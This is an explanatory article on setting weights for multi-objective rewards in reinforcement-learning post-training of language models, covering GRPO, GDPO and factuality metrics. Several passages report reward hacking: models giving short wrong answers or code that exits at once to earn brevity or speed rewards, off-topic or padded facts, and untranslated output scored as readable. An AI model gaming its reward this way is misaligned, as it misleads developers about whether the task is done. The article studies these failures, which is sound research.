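# Choosing the weights of a multi-objective reward without overfitting to the evaluation benchmarks

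## Training a model on several rewards at once

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns language by predicting the next token across a very large body of text, and developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training, called post-training, uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

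Developers usually want an answer to have several qualities. An answer about a medicine, for example, should be correct, complete enough to act on, and about the medicine the user named. Developers commonly compute one number for each quality, multiply each number by a weight, and add up the results. The choice of weights changes how the trained model behaves. If the developer chooses them using the same benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on which the finished model's scores are later reported, those scores may overstate how good the model is.

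### How reinforcement learning changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple training loop. The model generates responses to prompts, a reward procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters according to the scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The loop then repeats with the adjusted model. The algorithm uses only the score, however it was produced. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. Elsewhere it often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

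A single score means little by itself, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. The older standard method handles this with another network, the critic, which estimates what reward to expect and has to be about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, scores them all, and compares each score with the group's average. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the formula for this comparison, the advantage:

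advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers to one prompt earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. The update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The advantage applies equally to every token of an answer, so an answer with forty true statements and ten false ones becomes more or less likely as a whole.

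GRPO needs one number per answer, which is why several rewards have to become one. With three of them the usual form is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Each r is a reward component, a number that stands in for one quality the developer wants. Each w is a reward weight, and a complete choice of all the w's is a weight setting. Combining several components into one number, by a weighted sum or otherwise, is called scalarization. Shen and colleagues regard the difficulty of using a weighted sum as structural, because it needs manual tuning and its components may push the model in conflicting directions. One of their examples is Kimi k1.5, whose developers combined checkable rewards, a learned reward model and a length reward with its own explicit weight.

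*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a small conflict between objectives. During training, a smaller model increasingly mixed languages within its reasoning. Adding a reward for consistent use of one language stopped the mixing. Results in mathematics held steady, but results in coding fell slightly. The developers accepted the loss because the output was easier to read, a trade-off they had to judge for themselves because no measurement could settle it.

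### Precision, coverage and helpfulness

Three qualities recur in work on factual answers, and each has a more exact definition than its everyday name suggests.

Precision is the share of the claims in an answer that are correct. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) measures it by splitting a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculating the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, runs a web search for each, and uses a language model to decide whether the results support it. If an answer contains T such claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is S/T. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. When human annotators checked 320 claims for *VERISCORE*, the search results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest.

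Coverage is how much of the relevant correct information an answer contains. Measuring it strictly requires a complete list of the relevant facts, which most questions don't have. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 races, where timing data yield every checkable fact about a pit stop or an overtaking attempt. Other researchers approximate coverage using S, the number of correct claims in an answer. Song and colleagues divide S by a constant K, the median number of claims in the answers being compared, and cap the result at 1. The harmonic mean of this figure and precision is called F1@K. Others report S itself as the detail level.

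Helpfulness is how well an answer addresses the question. The usual measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The judge is usually another language model, and the reference answer often comes from the model before training. A win rate of 50% means the model's answers do as well as the reference answers.

For example, a model might give three replies to the question "Who was Ada Lovelace?" The short answer makes one claim, that she was an English mathematician. The long answer makes 50 claims about her life and work, 40 of them correct. The off-topic answer makes 30 claims about the history of weaving, all correct. In this example, 60 facts about Lovelace matter, and the long answer's 40 correct claims are all among them. The reference answer is an ordinary paragraph with ten claims, eight of them correct. K is 30, the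 median of the three replies' claim counts.

| | Short answer | Long answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Correct claims (detail level) | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Precision | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| F1@30 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Share of the 60 relevant facts | 2% | 67% | 0% |
| Likely verdict against the reference | loses | wins | loses |

Precision ranks the useless replies highest. The detail level corrects this for the short answer but not for the off-topic one, which gets a perfect F1@30. Only strict coverage and the comparison with a reference detect the off-topic answer. Strict coverage is rarely available, so the helpfulness component often has to check relevance as well. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports such off-topic answering in an early training run. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called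 him an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

Even among relevant answers, adding a claim can raise coverage while lowering precision. If the long answer gains one more claim with a 70% chance of being right, its expected number of correct claims rises from 40 to 40.7, but its expected precision falls from 80% to about 79.8%. Any claim less likely to be right than the answer's current average has both effects. A reward for precision alone therefore favours stopping early, while a reward for coverage alone favours adding any claim that has some chance of being right.

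In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained one model with five published methods and compared the results. The model with the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, gave one-sentence replies with an average of 0.4 supported claims. Before retraining, the model had 35.1% precision with 12 supported claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this shift to shorter replies as a common failure in training.

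Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, instead trained a model on medical questions with a reward for coverage only, measured against a checklist of what a good answer contains. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Their definition of precision is stricter than the one above, since a sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary. Answers became almost four times as long, and the judge preferred them to the original model's answers in only 3.1% of comparisons.

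In a customer-support system, more coverage went with more helpfulness, whereas in the medical experiment it went with much less. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained one version of the system on precision alone and another on coverage of verified claims from human operators' replies. The coverage version met the customer's need in 86.8% of cases, against 61.8% for the precision version, but 76.7% of its text answers contained a hallucination (an unsupported statement, a distortion of the evidence or a breach of the response rules), against 24.8%. The two experiments probably disagree partly because they measured helpfulness differently. A wordy or partly false reply can pass a check on whether it addresses the customer's need and still lose a direct comparison with another reply.

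Improving one quality does not always worsen another. When Ryu and colleagues rewarded precision and coverage together, both ended above the original model's, at 53.2% and 32.5%, and the win rate was 68%. A poorly trained model can improve on every quality at once, and the weights matter most when it no longer can.

### Objective, reward component, metric and grader

Discussions of such results often use one word, such as "factuality", for four different things. The objective is the quality the developer wants. The reward component is the number that represents that quality during training, and the benchmark metric is the number that represents it in evaluation. The grader is the program, model or person that produces either number.

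In the medical experiment, Ryu and colleagues wanted the model to give answers without errors or padding, so they included a precision score in the reward. A grader matched sentences to checklist items, sentences that served the same item shared its credit, and a sentence whose credit fell below a threshold counted as unnecessary. The evaluation metric was also called precision, but its grader judged directly whether each sentence was necessary and correct. Training used a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as the grader, and evaluation used the stronger GPT-5.4. On 40 sample answers, the training grader's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.71 with the majority verdict of three leading models, but only 0.53 on whether sentences were necessary. Using separate graders guards against one specific error, which is crediting a model with improvement when it has only adapted to the quirks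 of the grader that trained it.

Any of the four can diverge from the others. The DeepSeek-R1 report includes a training run in which the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. This is reward hacking, a rise in the reward that does not serve the objective. A metric can mislead in the same way. Stoianov and colleagues built a version of their support agent whose reward included matching the style and content of operators' standard replies. A judge that they had calibrated against human annotators preferred this version to the final one in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. With live customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version. The developers acknowledge that this closure rate is also a proxy, because a closed conversation is not necessarily a solved problem, and they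 tracked repeat contacts separately.

Changing the grader alone can change a score more than training does. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision dropped by about 20 points for every method that answered at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. Two runs of the same claim extractor on the same answers returned identical lists of claims less than half the time. In a separate comparison that still used web search for evidence, the researchers stopped crediting true claims that did not address the prompt, and precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. A precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it and what evidence the grader used.

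### Training, selection and test data

Data play three roles in this work. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters on training data. Developers then compare candidate models, including models trained with different weights, on selection data (also called validation data) and keep one. Finally, they use test data, which should have had no part in either step, to measure how well the chosen model does on new questions. The role of a dataset depends on how it is used, so a benchmark published as a test set becomes selection data once a developer uses it to choose a weight.

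The support agent shows all three. Stoianov and colleagues trained on 4,270 past conversations and kept 500 others for offline evaluation and model selection. One choice was the weight of a component that encouraged the agent to consult its knowledge base. Weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 gave offline hallucination rates of 32.5%, 26.7% and 30.7%, and they kept 0.2. The final agent's offline rate of 8.6% was also measured on data that had guided selection. For fresh evidence, the developers used live traffic. They compared several candidates in a nine-day trial and picked the one that closed 84.4% of conversations without an operator. In a separate eight-day test, that agent closed 80.8%. The old system closed 63.3% both times. The two tests ran at different times and counted cases differently, so the drop may not be due to selection, but only the second figure was not used to choose the agent.

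Many studies divide their data into fewer separate sets. Ryu and colleagues used 12,519 medical questions for training and 1,391 for testing, and they also used the test questions to compare values of β, which sets how much coverage counts relative to precision. They report this comparison openly, leave finding the best value to future work, and add results on outside benchmarks. Still, a reader who sees only the score for the better setting cannot tell how much of it reflects the model and how much reflects the search for a good setting. To interpret the results of any model trained on several rewards, a reader therefore needs to know who chose the weights and what data they used to compare the alternatives.

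## What a reward weight does in training

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate. If R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, an answer that gains one unit of r₂ and loses w₂/w₁ units of r₁ keeps the same reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so doubling every weight leaves the advantages unchanged and only the ratio matters. In versions that skip the division, doubling the weights doubles the advantages, which acts much like a larger learning step.

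### Reading a weight as an exchange rate

The reward that Chen and colleagues used for factual questions has three components:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·win

F is the number of correct claims and T the number of all claims, so the first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term is the detail level, which uses a logarithm so that each further correct claim adds less than the one before. The third is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if not. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content. Precision has a weight of 1, so λ and μ set how much the other two terms count relative to precision. With μ = 0.1, for example, beating the reference adds as much reward as a gain of ten percentage points in precision.

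For a given λ, one more correct claim adds less to the reward when the answer already has more correct claims. It raises the detail term by λ·log((F + 2)/(F + 1)), which is roughly λ/(F + 1) with natural logarithms. In the long answer about Ada Lovelace, 40 of the 50 claims are correct, so the detail in one more correct claim adds as much reward as about 0.24 points of precision at λ = 0.1 and 1.2 points at λ = 0.5. For an answer with eight correct claims, the same two weights give 1.1 and 5.3 points.

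A new claim also changes precision itself, and it may turn out to be wrong. If it has a probability p of being correct, the expected change in reward, leaving the judge's verdict aside, is

(F + p)/(T + 2) − F/(T + 1) + λ·p·log((F + 2)/(F + 1))

For the long answer, this is positive when p exceeds 78% at λ = 0, 70% at λ = 0.1 and 48% at λ = 0.5. So λ determines how likely a claim must be to be true before adding it raises the expected reward, and at λ = 0.5 even a claim with a 50% chance of being true does so.

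The choice of λ can also reverse the ranking of whole answers. Suppose a more careful answer than the long one makes 20 claims, 19 of them correct. At λ = 0.1, the careful answer's reward is 1.20 and the long answer's is 1.16. At λ = 0.5, the long answer's reward is higher, 2.64 to 2.40. The two rewards are equal at a λ of about 0.17.

### Nominal and effective weight

A component's nominal weight is the coefficient the developer gives it in the reward. Its effective weight is its actual influence on training, which can be very different. For example, if all the answers to a prompt get the same score on a component, that component has no influence on training for that prompt, however large its nominal weight.

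Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a formula for this influence. For large groups, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) ÷ (σ·σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the component, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If the components vary independently, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. Two independent components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, although a plain sum weights them equally. Multiplying a component by a weight also multiplies its standard deviation, so its pull depends on the product wᵢσᵢ.

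Suppose that among the answers to one prompt, precision has a standard deviation of 0.05, the logarithmic detail term 0.4 and the win component 0.5. With nominal weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted standard deviations are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.05. All three therefore influence training about equally, even though precision has ten times the weight of each of the others. If every answer beats the reference later in training, the win component stops contributing, and the balance changes even though the weights stay the same.

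Units matter for the same reason. Recording precision from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies its effective weight by 100 unless the developer divides the nominal weight by 100. Ichihara and colleagues prove that such rescaling can change which answers GRPO ranks higher.

Their translation experiment shows the harm this can do in practice. They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and under GRPO its score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. In one example, the trained model returned a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. Two other base models also lost accuracy under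 GRPO on this task, but the judge still rated them at or above their starting points, so an imbalance in spread does not always make a model worse overall.

Components can also depend on one another, so a single weight may not show how much reward an outcome adds. The code-writing reward in Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), *CorrGRPO*, includes 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. A program must pass each check before it can pass the next. From these components, a program that passes every test therefore earns 0.60 more than one that only runs without errors, and 0.95 more than one with invalid syntax.

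### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO loses further information when it adds the components before normalizing them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates this with two answers and two yes/no rewards of equal weight, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population standard deviation would give −1 and +1 in both cases.) An answer that satisfies both rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than an answer that satisfies one, when the other answer satisfies neither.

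Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group and only then adds the results. For reward k it computes

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) ÷ group standard deviation of rₖ

The weights apply to these normalized values:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A last step subtracts the mean of A over the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge. Leaving it out of the arithmetic, the two-answer case looks like this:

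| First answer earns | Second answer earns | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither reward | one reward | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| neither reward | both rewards | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| one reward | both rewards | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| only reward 1 | only reward 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If reward 1 in the bottom row has a weight of 1 and reward 2 has a weight of 0.75, the totals are 1 and 0.75, and GRPO again returns +0.71 and −0.71. It would return the same values if the lower weight were 0.25. With two answers, the weights therefore determine which answer GRPO favours but not how strongly. Under GDPO, the first answer's advantage is 0.18 when the lower weight is 0.75 and 0.53 when it is 0.25, so the strength of the preference depends on the weights.

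GDPO also removes the problem of units, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels them, but the exchange rate between precision and detail then varies from prompt to prompt. Equal weights now trade one standard deviation of precision for one standard deviation of detail. In the earlier example, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.4, one unit of the logarithmic detail term is worth 12.5 points of precision. On another prompt, where the spread of precision is 0.20, it is worth 50. A developer who has decided how much precision to give up for a correct claim therefore cannot express that decision as a GDPO weight.

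Dividing by a small spread also magnifies small differences. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, construct a case in which nearly every answer already has the right format. GRPO rates two of the answers equally, while GDPO rates the one with the lower correctness score higher because its format is slightly better. Their method multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s measures how close the reward's average is to its maximum and γ sets how strongly the weight is reduced. With γ = 1, a format reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%. In mathematics, this method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, though each configuration was trained only once.

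The evidence that GDPO produces better models is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with five runs per method. GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Dropping the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained that way produced no correctly formatted output. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, applied GDPO to image captions, with continuous scores for precision, recall and language quality, and found it better than GRPO. Hu and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, found almost no difference between GDPO and GRPO in coding for three of four model sizes. Average scores on four benchmarks were 25.96% for GRPO and 25.95% for GDPO at the smallest size, and 47.28% and 48.88% at the largest.

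### When one reward is much easier than another

Even with normalized rewards, changing a weight may do very little. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems with two yes/no rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four weights for length. They also tested a conditioned length reward, which a response earns only if it is within the limit and correct. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult US school mathematics competition. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of responses over the length limit. Before this training, the model had 55.4% accuracy and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of responses.

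| Length weight | GRPO, plain length reward | GDPO, plain length reward | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

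With the plain reward, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of responses that exceeded the length limit. The share rose clearly only at 0.25, where it was still below 5%. Accuracy under GRPO rose by about a point with each reduction, so the weight had some effect, but it was small relative to the fourfold cut.

The likely reason is that brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. In the training curves for a smaller model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness dropped. Once all the answers to a prompt are short, the length reward no longer varies between them and its weight multiplies zero, but by then the model has already changed how it solves problems.

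Giving the easier objective a smaller weight may not protect the harder one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns 0.5, which makes correctness twice as valuable under the exchange-rate reading. On a problem that the model solves 40% of the time when it reasons at length, long reasoning earns 0.4 on average. A quick guess earns 0.5 for being short, even if it is always wrong. Lowering the length weight to 0.3 makes long reasoning the better choice on this problem, but not on one that the model solves only 20% of the time.

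*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model with two behaviours. One always earns an easy secondary reward, and the other aims at a harder primary reward and sometimes fails. Under GRPO's average update, any rule that treats the two rewards alike drives the policy towards the easy behaviour, even if the policy starts out favouring the hard one. With unequal weights, comparing expected rewards in the same model shows that the hard behaviour has the higher expected reward only if the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight is below the hard behaviour's success rate.

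Their experiments, on models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, follow the same pattern. A model rewarded for correctness and brevity learned to give a bare wrong answer of eight tokens. Models rewarded for correct and fast code wrote programs that exited at once and solved nothing. Lowering the weight on brevity or speed only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another. Normalizing each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues do, did not prevent the collapse either, because it equalizes the spread of the rewards but doesn't change how difficult each one is to obtain.

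Conditioning the easy reward on the hard one removes the incentive to guess, because a short wrong answer gets no reward. At a length weight of 1, this change raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's score before training, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of responses over the limit.

Liu and colleagues also report that changing a weight has more predictable effects once the reward is conditioned. The table supports this for GRPO, where the share of overlong responses rises steadily as the weight falls. For GDPO, nearly all of the change comes between weights of 1 and 0.75, and lowering the weight further has almost no effect. GDPO leads in accuracy by 4.4 points at a weight of 1 but by only 0.9 points at 0.25. The smaller differences may be noise, because the AIME set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and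 the paper reports no measure of variation between training runs.

Li, Woo and colleagues use a similar gate but don't assume that the developer knows which reward needs protecting. They first train briefly on each reward alone and use the one that moves the model least from its starting point as the anchor, reasoning that an exploitable reward causes a large shift. The other reward then counts only when an answer satisfies the anchor. A four-billion-parameter model trained with the gate solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained with a plain sum. Its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The procedure picked correctness as the anchor in every setting they tried.

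A reward term can also depend on a condition other than correctness. Ye and colleagues count language quality only when a caption's length relative to a reference caption is within a set range. They wanted to discourage both padding, which raises recall, and very short captions, which raise precision. They preferred this to a gradual length penalty, which they thought would push the model towards the reference length too early in training.

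### Other ways of combining rewards

Some developers keep the weighted sum but correct for spread in advance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model to summarize several documents at once. They measured each reward's standard deviation σ on about 5% of the training data and set its weight to 1/σ, which equalized the spreads and gave them a neutral starting point. They still had to choose how much each reward should count relative to the others, and they doubled the weight of the reward for covering the right topics because that factor performed best on development data.

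In their speech synthesis paper *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) divided each reward by its standard deviation in the current batch because the raw weighted sum did not follow the intended weights. They also tried assigning each prompt at random to a single reward, so that each weight became a share of the prompts and the rewards' units no longer mattered, but training converged more slowly.

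Other methods replace the sum. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a product in the safety training of GPT-5. One reward model scores a response's compliance with the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is helpfulness × safety. A severe violation therefore gets a reward of 0, however helpful the response is. A useless refusal also gets 0, but a refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives can score well because the helpfulness model counts indirect help.

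When the reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, halving the safety score cancels out a doubling of the helpfulness score. This reward has no explicit weight, but the developer makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether a borderline violation scores 0.7 or 0.3. In OpenAI's controlled experiment, the new training made responses to dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) safer than older refusal-based training did. The experiment changed the whole safety-training method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores.

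Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) rewarded each response for either safety or helpfulness, so the two scores were never traded off within one response. The reward was the safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. On untagged prompts, the unsafe responses it missed could earn full credit for helpfulness.

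A strict order of priority ranks answers by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. The reward for generating research proposals in *EvoIdeator* (2026) is meant to work this way. A judge checks five primary criteria, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary ones, such as writing and length. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise it is the number of all criteria met. As printed, this formula does not enforce the order. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7, while one that meets all nine scores 5. With yes/no criteria, a weighted sum would enforce it. If each primary criterion counts 5 and each secondary criterion counts 1, meeting all four secondary criteria cannot make up for missing a primary one.

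The invented scores below are for four responses to an untagged request with some potential for harm. They show how much the form of the combination matters.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum (0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × safety) | Product | Switch at 0.15 | Rank with safety strictly first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but unsafe | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Partial and safe | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
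| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Nearly complete, borderline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 3 |

The four methods give four different rankings. The sum puts the unsafe answer above the bare refusal. The product favours the partial answer, the switch favours the borderline one, and the strict order puts even a bare refusal above the borderline answer.

### Does a weight state a value judgement?

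A reward weight reflects how much a developer values an objective only if several conditions hold. A developer who gives correctness twice the weight of brevity does not necessarily think correctness matters twice as much.

Giving one component twice the weight of another makes one unit of the first worth twice as much as one unit of the second, so the units have to be meaningful. A yes/no reward for a correct answer has a natural unit, but the output of a learned reward model usually doesn't, and for many components the unit is an arbitrary result of how someone built the grader. A unit must also be worth the same everywhere on the scale, unless the developer has deliberately chosen a curve, as with the logarithm for detail. A developer who cares more about raising precision from 50% to 60% than from 90% to 100% can't express that with a weight on plain precision.

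The training algorithm has to preserve the exchange rate that the weights set between components. GRPO does so in one respect, because it always ranks the answers to a prompt by their weighted sum. If the units are sound, the weights then express a judgement about which of two answers is better. They do not determine how much each component influences training overall, which depends on the spread of its scores. GDPO gives the developer more control over that influence, but its exchange rate changes from prompt to prompt.

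When a model learns to give short wrong answers to hard problems for a reward of 0.5, training may have distorted the developer's values, or it may have carried them out. A developer who really would trade one correct answer for two short ones should prefer a certain 0.5 to a 40% chance of 1. Under Li, Woo and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, whether this collapse counts as hacking depends on the true reward, meaning what the developer actually wants, and the training procedure has no access to it. Most developers would be dismayed by a model that guesses, which suggests that the weight did not reflect what they wanted. They probably meant that the finished model should be accurate first and brief where possible, which is a judgement about the overall result and not about how much one short answer is worth.

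No fixed weight can express a judgement of that kind. The weight that produces an accurate and reasonably brief model depends on how often the model succeeds at the task, which changes with the model, the prompts and the stage of training. So two developers with identical values may need different weights, and the same developer may need a new weight for the next model.

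## How weights are chosen in practice

Developers can't work out the right weights from values alone, so they usually train models with several weight settings, compare the results and keep one. In a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement learning experts had used trial and error to design a reward. Other developers compute the weights from a formula, let a rule adjust them during training, or have a language model write the whole reward. These approaches replace some choices with others, and someone still has to decide which version works best.

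### Five weight settings for a factuality reward

Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta, documented their choice of weights unusually fully in the study of factual answers that they published in August 2025 and revised in July 2026. Their reward, described earlier, is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·win

for an answer with F correct claims out of T, where the base model supplies the reference answer.

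The researchers report that, in simpler versions of this reward, rewarding precision alone led to much shorter, less detailed answers, and adding a reward for detail left room for off-topic facts, as in the Leon Wildes answer. Padding is harder to notice than off-topic facts because the answer stays near the subject but fills up with true but general statements that do little to answer the question.

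The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They generated 7,000 fact-seeking questions, fine-tuned the model on answers to 3,000 of them, and used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning. They tried five weight settings and evaluated the resulting models on six benchmarks of questions that call for long factual answers. The table shows the averages over the six benchmarks.

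| Setting | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

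The main model, which produced the paper's headline results, has λ = 0, so its reward has no detail term. Its answers still contain 23% more correct claims than the base model's. One reason may be the 1 in the denominator of the precision term, which discourages very short answers. A single correct claim earns 1/2, or 0.50, while 30 correct claims out of 40 earn 30/41, or 0.73. This would also fit the result for precision alone, where the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 but the number of correct ones rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The much shorter answers that the researchers describe do not appear in that run and may come from earlier experiments.

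Setting λ = 0.01 and μ = 0 gave the highest precision and the second-highest number of correct claims, so a developer who looked only at precision and detail would probably have picked it. But the judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the base model's in only 36.9% of comparisons, and the researchers found padding in its answers.

Among the three settings with μ = 0.1, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increased the number of correct claims by half and lowered precision by only 1.1 points, but the win rate fell by 8.7 points. Without training the models, the developers could not have learned from the reward formula that more detail would reduce helpfulness but barely lower precision.

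Chen and colleagues consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable when μ is 0.1. They would choose based on whether a developer prefers more accurate, direct answers or more detailed ones that sometimes include related information. They add that their main conclusions hold for either value, and the table supports this. Using λ = 0.01 instead of 0 would have changed the gain in precision from 23.1 to 22.1 points and the gain in correct claims from 23% to 40%, and the win rate would still have been above 50%.

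The researchers compared the five settings on the same six benchmarks they used for the headline results, and neither the paper nor its appendices describe a separate selection set. All five settings raised precision by at least 22 points, so the gain in precision does not depend on which one they chose. But only two had a win rate above 50%, so the finding that helpfulness did not suffer depends on the choice.

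The evidence for that finding is also weaker than it looks from the average. The main model's win rate was 65.2% on one benchmark and 59.8% on another, but between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four. One of those four, FAVA, has 141 questions, so its win rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. The helpfulness result would therefore benefit most from a test on new questions.

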